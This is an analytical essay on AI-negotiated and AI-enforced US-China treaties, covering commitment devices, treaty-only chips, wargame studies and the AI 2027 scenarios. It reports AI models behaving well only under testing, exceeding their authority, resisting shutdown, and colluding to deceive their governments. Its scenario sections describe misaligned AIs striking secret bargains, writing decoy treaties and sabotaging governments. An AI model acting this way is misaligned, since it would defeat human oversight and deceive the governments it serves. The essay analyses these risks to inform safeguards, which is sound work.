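### Checking and replacing the agents

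Inspectors could read the reasoning that an agent writes out before it acts, but the agent doesn't always reach its answer that way. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. The models correctly described the method for identifying such rules and gave plausible answers, but further questions showed that they hadn't used the method. A model may also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

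*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments might settle for testing the agents until both sides accept their decisions. People already treat human judges this way, since nobody can read a judge's mind. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the agents in use are the ones that passed, perhaps by comparing each model with an approved copy. Such checks are probably easier than finding out what every official has ordered, but they would not reveal agents running in a hidden data centre.

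A state could also retrain or replace its agents. The treaty can't simply ban new versions, because developers release them every few months. It could require agents to ensure that their successors also follow the treaty, but the agents would need so much access and authority that a misaligned one could do great harm. A safer option would be to allow only certified versions and lock them against changes.

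The state could still switch its agents off, but the guarantee has some value if losing them would hurt the state. In the earlier three-period example, the rising state promised its rival 20 in each of the last two periods, so it would save 40 by breaking its word. If the agents ran its ports, banks and army, the state might lose more than 40 by removing them, and it would do better to keep its promise. If they did only minor jobs, the guarantee would be very weak.

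*Treaty-Following AI* accepts that today's agents are too unreliable to guarantee promises. A model that exceeds its authorised scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, can't be trusted to comply with a treaty.

### Promises that take effect together

Neither state wants to bind itself while the other remains free. A conditional commitment avoids this problem because it takes effect only if the other side makes a matching one.

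*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 3)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that countries could do this through their own laws. Each law would state what the country offered and on what conditions, and would commit it to the largest set of actions that all the countries' laws allowed. Suppose an American law offered to shut down up to 30 percent of the country's AI chips if China shut down at least the same share, and a Chinese law offered up to 20 percent on the same terms. Both countries would have to shut down 20 percent. If only one of them passed its law, nothing would happen, so either country could safely pass its law first.

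The weakness is that a legislature can repeal its own law. Heitzig and colleagues add that domestic politics or unrest may prevent a government from keeping its agreements.

### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can make a conditional commitment that no legislature has to uphold. Suppose two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before choosing.

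The United States submits a program that goes slowly if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If China submits the same program, both go slowly and get 3. If China submits anything else, the American program races and China gets 1 at most. Neither state can gain by changing its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

In this version, cooperation would fail if the two programs differed by a comma. A better program would go slowly whenever the other would go slowly against it, but two such programs might simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) with a program that goes slowly without checking, say, 5 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs are paired, the chain of simulations ends after about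 20 steps on average, when one program goes slowly without checking and all the others copy it. Against this program, a state that always raced would get 1.15 on average, instead of 3.

Programs like these are short, and people wrote them to be understood. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists of billions or trillions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, compares the study of these networks to psychology. Researchers can't look inside a network and find a list of its goals, so they have to watch how it behaves in experiments. China could test an American model on thousands of cases, but the United States would be reluctant to hand over the model, and even good results might not hold outside the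 tests.

AI may eventually make itself easier to understand. In the scenario, one AI rewrites much of its own network as ordinary code, though the code is very long and obscure. But even a perfectly readable program can guarantee only what it controls, so if the president can overrule the AI, China learns little from reading its code about whether a promise will be kept.

### Chips that run only treaty-abiding AI

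An appendix to *AI 2027* describes a scenario with a stronger guarantee, in which two rival states jointly design a superintelligence, Consensus-1, that will always obey their treaty, whatever anyone later orders. Both states replace their existing AI systems with it and install new chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI.

A chip could enforce this by running only models digitally signed by both governments. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss sealing each chip in a secure box with a device that monitors the chip's activity. Both countries would help design the boxes and supervise their installation, and inspectors would regularly check them for signs of tampering.

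The factories that make advanced chips would have to switch to the new design, and inspectors would have to make sure they produced nothing else. In the scenario, this takes months, with superintelligent AI directing the work. Today, bringing a new chip from design to mass production usually takes years. Once production began, the new chips could soon outnumber the old ones. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip was a treaty chip, treaty chips would make up half the stock after one year and three-quarters after two, even if nobody removed any old ones.

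The two states would replace their chips at the same pace, starting with the most important, so that neither gained by stopping early. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a state that broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight 30 percent of its own AI infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. If each side started with 100 units of compute, the cheater would have 70 units against 130.

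But the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China. If it broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would still have almost twice as much compute as its opponents, even with its own treaty chips counted against it. It would stay ahead until the replacement was about 47 percent complete. China would be outmatched from the start. Compute is a crude measure of strength, but it suggests that China should ask the United States to replace its chips first. The United States could probably do so safely, since China would be too weak to exploit the gap.

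Kokotajlo and colleagues think it would be enough for a large majority of chips on each side to run the new AI, which would then search for hidden data centres, so the plan doesn't require the states to find every chip themselves. This is an advantage over a pause, in which a small secret project could overtake states that had stopped. Under the plan, such a project would have to compete with a superintelligence running on most of the world's chips. The project could still do terrible damage if attack was much easier than defence, as it might be with biological weapons.

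A state could try to undo the arrangement by breaking open the boxes or by secretly making ordinary chips again. It could also hide a flaw in the original design, which inspectors would be less likely to notice. But cutting off the power would be simplest. The AI could prevent that only if it controlled enough of the country's army and infrastructure to resist the government. Kokotajlo and colleagues intend it to have that much control, so that a government would have to win a civil war before attacking the other country.

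A guarantor strong enough to hold a superpower to its promise could also overthrow that superpower if the guarantor were faulty. No government should accept such a guarantor before researchers have learned to align superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that designing one is impossible today. A guarantor therefore does little to make the race to the first aligned superintelligence safer, but it could help rivals that both survived the race avoid a war afterwards.

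### Threats and commitment races

A state that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In Fearon's example of two players dividing $100, fighting is worth $30 to each. Suppose the United States builds an AI that will start a war unless America gets $69, and nobody can switch it off. China does better to accept the remaining $31 than to fight, so the United States gains $19 compared with an even split. China has the same reason to commit first. If each commits to demanding $69 before it learns what the other has done, they fight.

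Kokotajlo described this danger in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. Each side has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. It may even prefer not to find out what the other has done, because a state that knows it faces an unbreakable threat has a reason to give in. AI systems that think much faster than people might finish such a race before diplomats knew it had begun.

One answer, suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, is to reject unfair demands just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If China thought an even split was fair, it would accept a US demand for $69 about half the time, and the United States could then expect no more than $50. China would accept a demand for $52 about 90 percent of the time, so small disagreements about fairness would rarely cause a war. But the policy deters only a rival that knows about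 it before committing to a demand.

An AI guarantor that enforces only what both sides have signed is harder to use for extortion. But the methods that make an AI keep a treaty even if its government later orders otherwise could also make it carry out a threat.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An AI that nobody could overrule would enforce a treaty even if its terms were mistaken. For example, governments might need to lower a limit on training compute as methods improve, but the AI would keep enforcing the old limit. If the two governments could amend the treaty together, they could fix mistakes that hurt both, but a state that benefited from a mistake could block the change.

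An expiry date would bring back the commitment problem. In the three-period example, a guarantee that ended after the second period would leave the declining state with only 120, so it would prefer to fight now for 130. The rising state could prevent this by giving it more than 30 in the second period. An expiring treaty therefore has to deliver most of its benefits early. A tribunal is another compromise, because its rulings can change while the agents' duty to obey them remains.

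### When AGIs would still fight

In *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argue that AGIs might fight each other even if they could prove what they know and bind themselves to a deal. Those abilities would remove the two main reasons Fearon gives for war between rational states.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows how programs could share secrets safely. Each program reveals what it knows only if the other's code commits it not to exploit the information. In 1904, Japan could have shown its war plans to such a program and proved its strength without losing the advantage of surprise. But the method requires each side to verify the other's code, and AGIs built from neural networks may be too hard to read, so they may not be able to use it when they need to.

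AGIs that could read and bind each other might still commit to incompatible demands. Greater intelligence would help them predict each other but would not make them agree on what is fair. Some might not even see war as a loss, for example if they placed no value on human cities. Training might also accidentally produce something like spite, a desire to harm a rival for its own sake.

An optimist could reply that AGIs would foresee a clash of demands and prepare a way to avoid fighting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé support this in a 2024 paper on programs that can renegotiate. If two programs' demands are incompatible and both allow renegotiation, they switch to a settlement instead of fighting. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each prefers to submit such a program. But renegotiation guarantees each player only the worst share it could get in any settlement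 that wastes nothing, which might be little better than war. The optimist's reply also doesn't address an AGI that wants to fight.

In *AI 2027*, two superintelligences quickly divide the resources of space according to how powerful each side is. This assumes that they agree on how to measure power and on how much a given advantage is worth. If one measured power by compute and the other by nuclear weapons, their demands could add up to more than the total available, even if both calculated perfectly.

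## How an AI broker can fail or betray its principals

An AI broker acts for one or more governments, its principals. It can find terms that everyone accepts and still leave them with a bad treaty if it makes a mistake, favours its maker, pursues its own goals, or has been tampered with.

### Four kinds of failure

Mistakes are the most likely failure. If an AI drafts a treaty with 200 provisions and has a 0.5 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 percent. If the mistake is in the text, such as a compute limit set too high, the two governments can amend it once they notice. A verifier's mistake is more dangerous, because a false report of cheating could end the treaty before anyone finds the error.

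An AI might favour its maker, whether a state or a company. An adviser built by a leading AI company might recommend banning the training of large new models while exempting existing ones. That could be a sensible treaty, but it would also protect the company from competitors. Favouritism can also be accidental. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude played both sides of a confrontation between the United States and China, with only the country names changed. Claude struck China in 10 of 12 trials when playing the United States, but never struck when playing China. The test was informal, and a related bias did not appear in another Claude model, Opus 5.5. But if China found a bias like this in a mediator, it would have reason to reject everything the mediator proposed, including fair terms.

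An AI that has been tampered with can pass every test and fail only in an important negotiation. A spy agency might alter a rival state's AI adviser so that it exaggerates how badly the rival would do without a treaty, and the rival would then accept poor terms. If the rival found out later, it would probably withdraw. Even if nobody had tampered with the adviser, a government that regretted signing could claim that somebody had, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

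An AI with its own goals might steer both governments towards terms that made the AI harder to switch off. Each government would be looking for signs that the treaty favoured the other, so both might miss terms that favoured the AI. Today's models may not have such long-term goals, but they sometimes exceed their authority, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A negotiating agent told to reach a deal could similarly do harm by offering a concession its government had never approved, because that was the quickest way to reach agreement.

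A clause that exempts small data centres from inspection could result from any of these failures, and the text alone wouldn't show which.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do in a crisis. These experiments test models as national leaders rather than as brokers, but a model that chooses badly as a leader might also give a leader bad advice.

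*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight AI agents, all using the same model, each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and could message each other. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for calming the situation to 60 for using nuclear weapons.

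All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up its armed forces, although disarmament was an option. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7 percent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4-Base's explanation for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that models may have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which seems to cover how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate.

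Those models are now obsolete. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their intentions and then privately chose their actions. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

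Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one.

The models behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. The win counts in the table exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
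|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage of it. A government that had tested it only in unhurried negotiations would have been badly misled about how it would behave in the last hours of a crisis.

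Claude was reliable mainly when little was at stake. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at the lower levels of conflict. At the middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. This is worrying for treaties that build trust through small steps, since a party's record on small promises may not predict whether it will keep large ones.

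### How far the rules and prompts drive the results

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that acts more aggressively usually gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. In one game, Claude was about one point from total victory with two turns left when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. A model that offered a concession while its rival held firm would lose territory, so the absence of concessions may mean only that the models were playing to win.

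The rules also produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, because a simulated accident could replace a model's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne for still describing GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. It adds that both games ended immediately, so nobody could see how the players would have reacted to learning that the escalation was unintended.

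Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. War on the Rocks calls his paper more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the AI companies' best models.

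The rules can't explain everything, since different models behaved differently under the same ones. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. AI players have shown restraint in other games too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put them in charge of two nuclear powers with a bitter border dispute. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, but the players staged nuclear demonstrations and went several turns without a war.

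Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly affect how much it escalates a conflict. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small Mistral model that had little safety training. When they told it to think about ways to reduce tension before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random reduced the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

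Instructions can also make models more likely to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. Describing the situation in terms of coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 percent. In one game, a Mistral model playing the United States chose coercive actions while justifying them in the language of law and institutions. It invented no facts, so a check for false statements would have found nothing wrong. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike but will choose an action when the same decision is presented as an academic game.

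A government that controls its adviser's instructions can use this sensitivity to wording to make the adviser more cautious with very little effort, but anyone else who can change the instructions can exploit it too. Fewer than 50 extra words transformed the behaviour of Elbaum and Panter's model, and an intruder could add that many unnoticed. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer agents achieved their countries' aims. An adviser that avoids conflict by conceding too much would be a poor negotiator, as GPT-5.2's losses without a deadline suggest.

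Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no government should use games that use language models to inform policy without a safety case, a documented argument for their safety that others can check. One concern is that a language model may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. In Rivera and colleagues' game, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote the summary of each day's consequences, and the agents then responded to it.

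Even a realistic wargame would be little help in predicting how a model handles a treaty. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes decisions about arms control, but all of its arms-control prompts contain a local official's opinion. It therefore can't show how easily such an opinion would sway a model, which is one of the first things a government would want to know about its adviser.

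### Advisers that are too persuasive

Governments usually discover bad advice by arguing with the adviser, but this works less well if the adviser can win arguments even when it is wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten British policy questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking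 to a human.

The difference also affected what people did with their money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up barely correlated with how many of its claims were wrong.

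When a leader feels convinced that a treaty is good, that is normally some evidence that it is, but a very persuasive AI can weaken this evidence. Suppose half of all proposed deals are good, and a human adviser who argues for every one of them convinces the president of 80 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones. A deal that convinces the president then has a 67 percent chance of being good. A more persuasive AI might convince the president of 95 percent of the good deals and 80 percent of the bad ones. The chance would then fall to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent chance for any proposed deal, even though the president would feel surer than before.

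Persuasiveness matters for all four failures because a persuasive AI can convince its government to accept the AI's honest mistake as easily as a clause that helps the AI's maker. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and that a misaligned AI might persuade its auditors.

Presidents are harder to persuade than paid survey participants, because they have staff who can check claims and rivals who will attack a bad deal. The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, so a government could wait before it signs. It could also make its AI adviser write short messages slowly. But short, slow messages make an AI adviser much less useful, and a government may not feel able to wait months if it thinks its rival is about to build AGI.

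### Collusion between negotiators

Suppose the United States and China each send an AI to negotiate, and both AIs would prefer that nobody could switch them off. Both governments want a clause that lets either of them shut down any AI the treaty relies on. Each AI tells its own government that the other side refuses the clause. Both governments drop the clause to save the treaty, and neither learns that the other wanted the clause too.

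Agents are usually said to collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) adds that they must communicate, explicitly or implicitly, since otherwise they are only coordinating. But the two AI negotiators might be able to mislead their governments without communicating about it, if each could predict what the other wanted. Inspectors who read all their messages would then find nothing suspicious.

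Two AIs could easily have more in common with each other than with the states they serve. They would have learned from much of the same text, and some Chinese models also learn from the answers of American ones, so a flaw in one could appear in the other. Any restrictions the treaty placed on AI would also apply to both. In *AI 2027*, two superintelligences make a secret bargain with each other. But misaligned AIs need not share goals. If both wanted control of the same data centres, they would be rivals, and one might expose the other.

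Some evidence suggests that AI agents can cooperate without being told to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two equally patient agents set prices over many rounds. In all ten trials they settled on steady prices of about $1.80, which the paper classes as collusive, and their written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding a price war. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with each other without permission.

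The pricing agents, though, harmed customers and probably served their owners well, so a steady price between two sellers is weak evidence that AI negotiators would collude against their own governments. The pricing paper also describes this sort of cooperation as fragile, as its title suggests.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) asks whether methods that work against human collusion could work against AI. Competition authorities often break up cartels by promising leniency to the first member that confesses. A government could promise to keep running whichever AI reported the other, but this would help only if the AI cared about continuing to run and believed the promise. Punishing collusion is also difficult because, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes, it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI in the traditional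 sense, so a treaty would probably have to forbid particular actions instead of conspiracies.

### Advisers from different makers

A government could ask several AI systems from different companies to review the same draft treaty. If each of two systems misses 10 percent of the flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. The second system also has no reason to favour the first one's maker, and an intruder would have to tamper with both.

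But the advisers' mistakes are probably related. Models trained on similar text may misread the same clause in the same way, and in the worst case two advisers miss as many flaws as one. Washington's advisers would probably all be American, because it would be reluctant to show its negotiating position to a Chinese model, and companies in the same country may also share an interest in weak regulation.

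If the advisers disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. A president could have one argue for the treaty and another against it, so that neither could win just by making more claims. But the president would then have to check about 70 claims instead of 37.

### Small clauses that people can check

A treaty made of short, separate clauses would be easier for people to understand. For example, experts could check a clause that required each country to list every data centre above a certain size, and the governments could drop that clause without losing the rest of the treaty. This is a good defence against mistakes because it limits the damage any one mistake can do.

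Checking a treaty clause by clause is a weaker defence against an AI that is trying to deceive its principals, since clauses that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. One clause might define training as building a model from scratch, and another might leave updates to existing models unrestricted. Together they would let a company turn an old model into a far more powerful one.

Separate clauses also make it harder to trade one issue for another. In the earlier example, a low compute limit with intrusive inspections was worth 70 points to each side. If China could later drop the inspections and keep the low limit, the treaty would be worth 100 to China and nothing to the United States. The two clauses would have to be linked so that ending one also ends the other, and the more such links a treaty has, the harder it is for people to check.

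### Human ratification

Governments could require people to approve anything an AI negotiates. If a legislature takes several months to review an agreement, critics have time to find mistakes and the effects of persuasion have time to fade. Ratification is also a good safeguard against an agent that exceeds its authority, since its promises would not bind anyone until people approved them.

However, legislators might rely on the same AI systems to explain the treaty, and approve it without understanding it. They also see only the final text, so in the example of the missing shutdown clause, they could read all of it without learning that both governments had wanted the clause. Officials from the two countries could discover this by talking to each other directly, which is a good reason to keep some human negotiators even if the AIs are better at finding terms.

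Ratification also covers the treaty but not the decisions an AI makes under it. An AI verifier may have to judge hundreds of data centres each month, and no legislature could vote on every verdict.

### Models that both sides examine

The two governments could choose a single model as mediator or verifier and test it together. Each could check for bias against itself by swapping the countries' names, as Fitoussi did. These tests would catch many mistakes and the cruder kinds of favouritism.

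Testing would be less likely to catch deliberate tampering or hidden goals, because a model can behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The tests would also have to include deadlines, threats and varied wording, since GPT-5.2 would have looked safe in games without a deadline. No set of tests can cover everything that might happen in a real crisis.

Joint examination also creates a danger, because a government that can experiment with a copy of the mediator can search for wording that tilts the mediator's proposals in its favor, and save that wording for the real negotiations. The governments could limit this by testing only in the same room, or by changing the model slightly afterwards, but then neither could be sure that the model it had tested was the one it was using.

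## Scenarios in which AIs negotiate the treaty

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, as they build superintelligence. The story has two endings, and in both, AI systems arrange a peace between the United States and China that hides a second bargain. The Chinese government never learns of the second bargain, and in one ending the American government doesn't either.

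By August 2027 in the story, AI systems do most AI research. OpenBrain's systems make its research 25 times as fast, while DeepCent, which is two months behind, gets a tenfold speedup. American companies together have 70 percent of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China has 10 percent. American diplomats consider a treaty that would halt research if an AI seemed to be going rogue. But the American government would rather extend its lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

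In October, a leaked memo reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

### The race ending

By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misaligned AI is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, and the race continues.

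The president behaves like the rising state in Powell's model. He mistakenly counts OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-5, as an American asset, when Agent-4 designed it to serve Agent-4.

Over the next few months, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. DeepCent's own misaligned model, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then tells its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments let AI run a huge military build-up, and by 2029 they have new missiles and interceptors, and swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers.

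The AIs then propose a way out, in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both countries to flourish, and the two countries install it under international monitoring. But the agreement is a sham treaty, one whose public terms hide a different bargain that its negotiators intend to carry out. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It waits until it is sure of winning, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

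In this ending, inspectors can confirm that each country has replaced its old AI with Consensus-1, and nobody cheats. But the inspectors have no independent way to determine Consensus-1's goals. The governments are also grateful to escape a danger that their own advisers had encouraged them to create.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the president responds by transferring to it most of the compute of five other American companies. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50 percent, five times China's share.

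By December 2027, American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, but China expects to fall behind because it has less compute. It wants both sides to slow down, and it considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss doing nothing, fighting, pausing AI development, merging their research into one international project, and creating an international regulator. Both countries have already worked on ways to verify compliance with an agreement. The talks still fail, mainly because neither government wants to appear to give in. Neither government, whatever its engineers think, is convinced that verification would catch the other cheating.

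OpenBrain then develops models that are both aligned and more capable. In February 2028 the president asks one of them, Safer-3, what to do about China. It describes three strategies. The United States could hold back and let China overtake it, race until it can crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. Safer-3 warns that China might go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it saw that the United States was trying to crush it. The president chooses to race, a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose". He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, he can make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

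An honest AI adviser describes a compromise to a president who is free to choose it. The president understands the option but turns it down because he wants to win, so better advice would not have changed his decision.

The two countries hold a summit in June, where the American delegates listen to OpenBrain's new superintelligence, Safer-4, through earpieces and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits, in easily deniable terms, that it does not care about China and wants to spend the rest of time gathering power, compute and interesting information. It asks what Safer-4 would offer in return for its help.

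Safer-4 represents the stronger side, so it gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

The AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which seems to give both countries almost everything they want. Consensus-1, running on the treaty-only chips described earlier, will enforce both the decoy and the secret bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Both governments agree to the treaty, and crowds in both countries welcome it.

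### How the treaty hides an American victory

Around 2030, protests for democracy spread through China. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, is followed by elections. The AIs have been planning this for years. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. The United States wins the complete victory the president hoped for in February 2028, without the war that Safer-3 warned about.

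China was like the declining state in the earlier three-period example, but a treaty it thought was binding took away its reason to fight. By the time the secret terms took effect, most of the chips in China were running an AI that would enforce them. The United States won because the decoy treaty kept China from acting during the last months in which it could have done serious damage.

It is less clear which Americans won. A committee of 10 to 20 company executives and government officials, including the president, controls the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could either give up this power to Congress and the public or keep it permanently. They expect that by 2030 its members would already know which it would do, even if nobody outside did.

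### Three superhuman AIs and a larger bargain

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, which becomes Deep-2. Both AIs are misaligned, and either would betray the other if it could seize power alone. Since neither can, they keep cooperating without a treaty to bind them.

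After the US government orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, the model publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including those of Russia, India and Brazil. The United States tries to win countries over by offering them a share of its compute if they let inspectors into their data centres. Its best model is now Elaris Labs' Elara-3, which, unlike Agent-4, is aligned.

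In December 2027, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have been encouraging the conflict, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they offer Elara-3 a bargain in which they leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 25 percent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

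Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty. At first, the countries enforce the treaty by turning off about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. It takes most of 2028 to make enough new chips for Consensus-1 to take over. Decades later, Chinese leaders lose power and realise that Deep-2 betrayed them.

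Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75 percent of space even though they would probably lose a war. If they had a 10 percent chance of winning everything, the American side could expect 90 percent of space from fighting, before counting the damage. It would therefore accept 25 percent only if it considered the damage at least as bad as losing another 65 percent of space. That is plausible, since most people care far more about their families than about distant galaxies. An AI that doesn't mind risking destruction can therefore get much more than its strength would suggest.

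Kokotajlo says this treaty comes "a bit too fast" and is "a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. The scenario's author agrees that the treaty could have collapsed, and chose the version in which it holds, largely because that was easier to model.

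The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both had problems. These attempts are weak evidence that rival AIs would settle on a joint successor, because the author took the idea from *AI 2027*.

### Who gained and who was deceived

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Three months in November 2027 | Small but growing in February 2028 | Narrow in December 2027 |
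| Compute | US companies 70%, China 10% | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% | US far ahead |
| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Who knew the real terms | Only the AIs | The AIs and the White House | The AIs and top US officials |
| Enforcement | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Consensus-1 on treaty-only chips | Mass shutdown, then Consensus-1 |
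| Result | Human extinction | US-led world government | US-led world government, with 75% of space lost |

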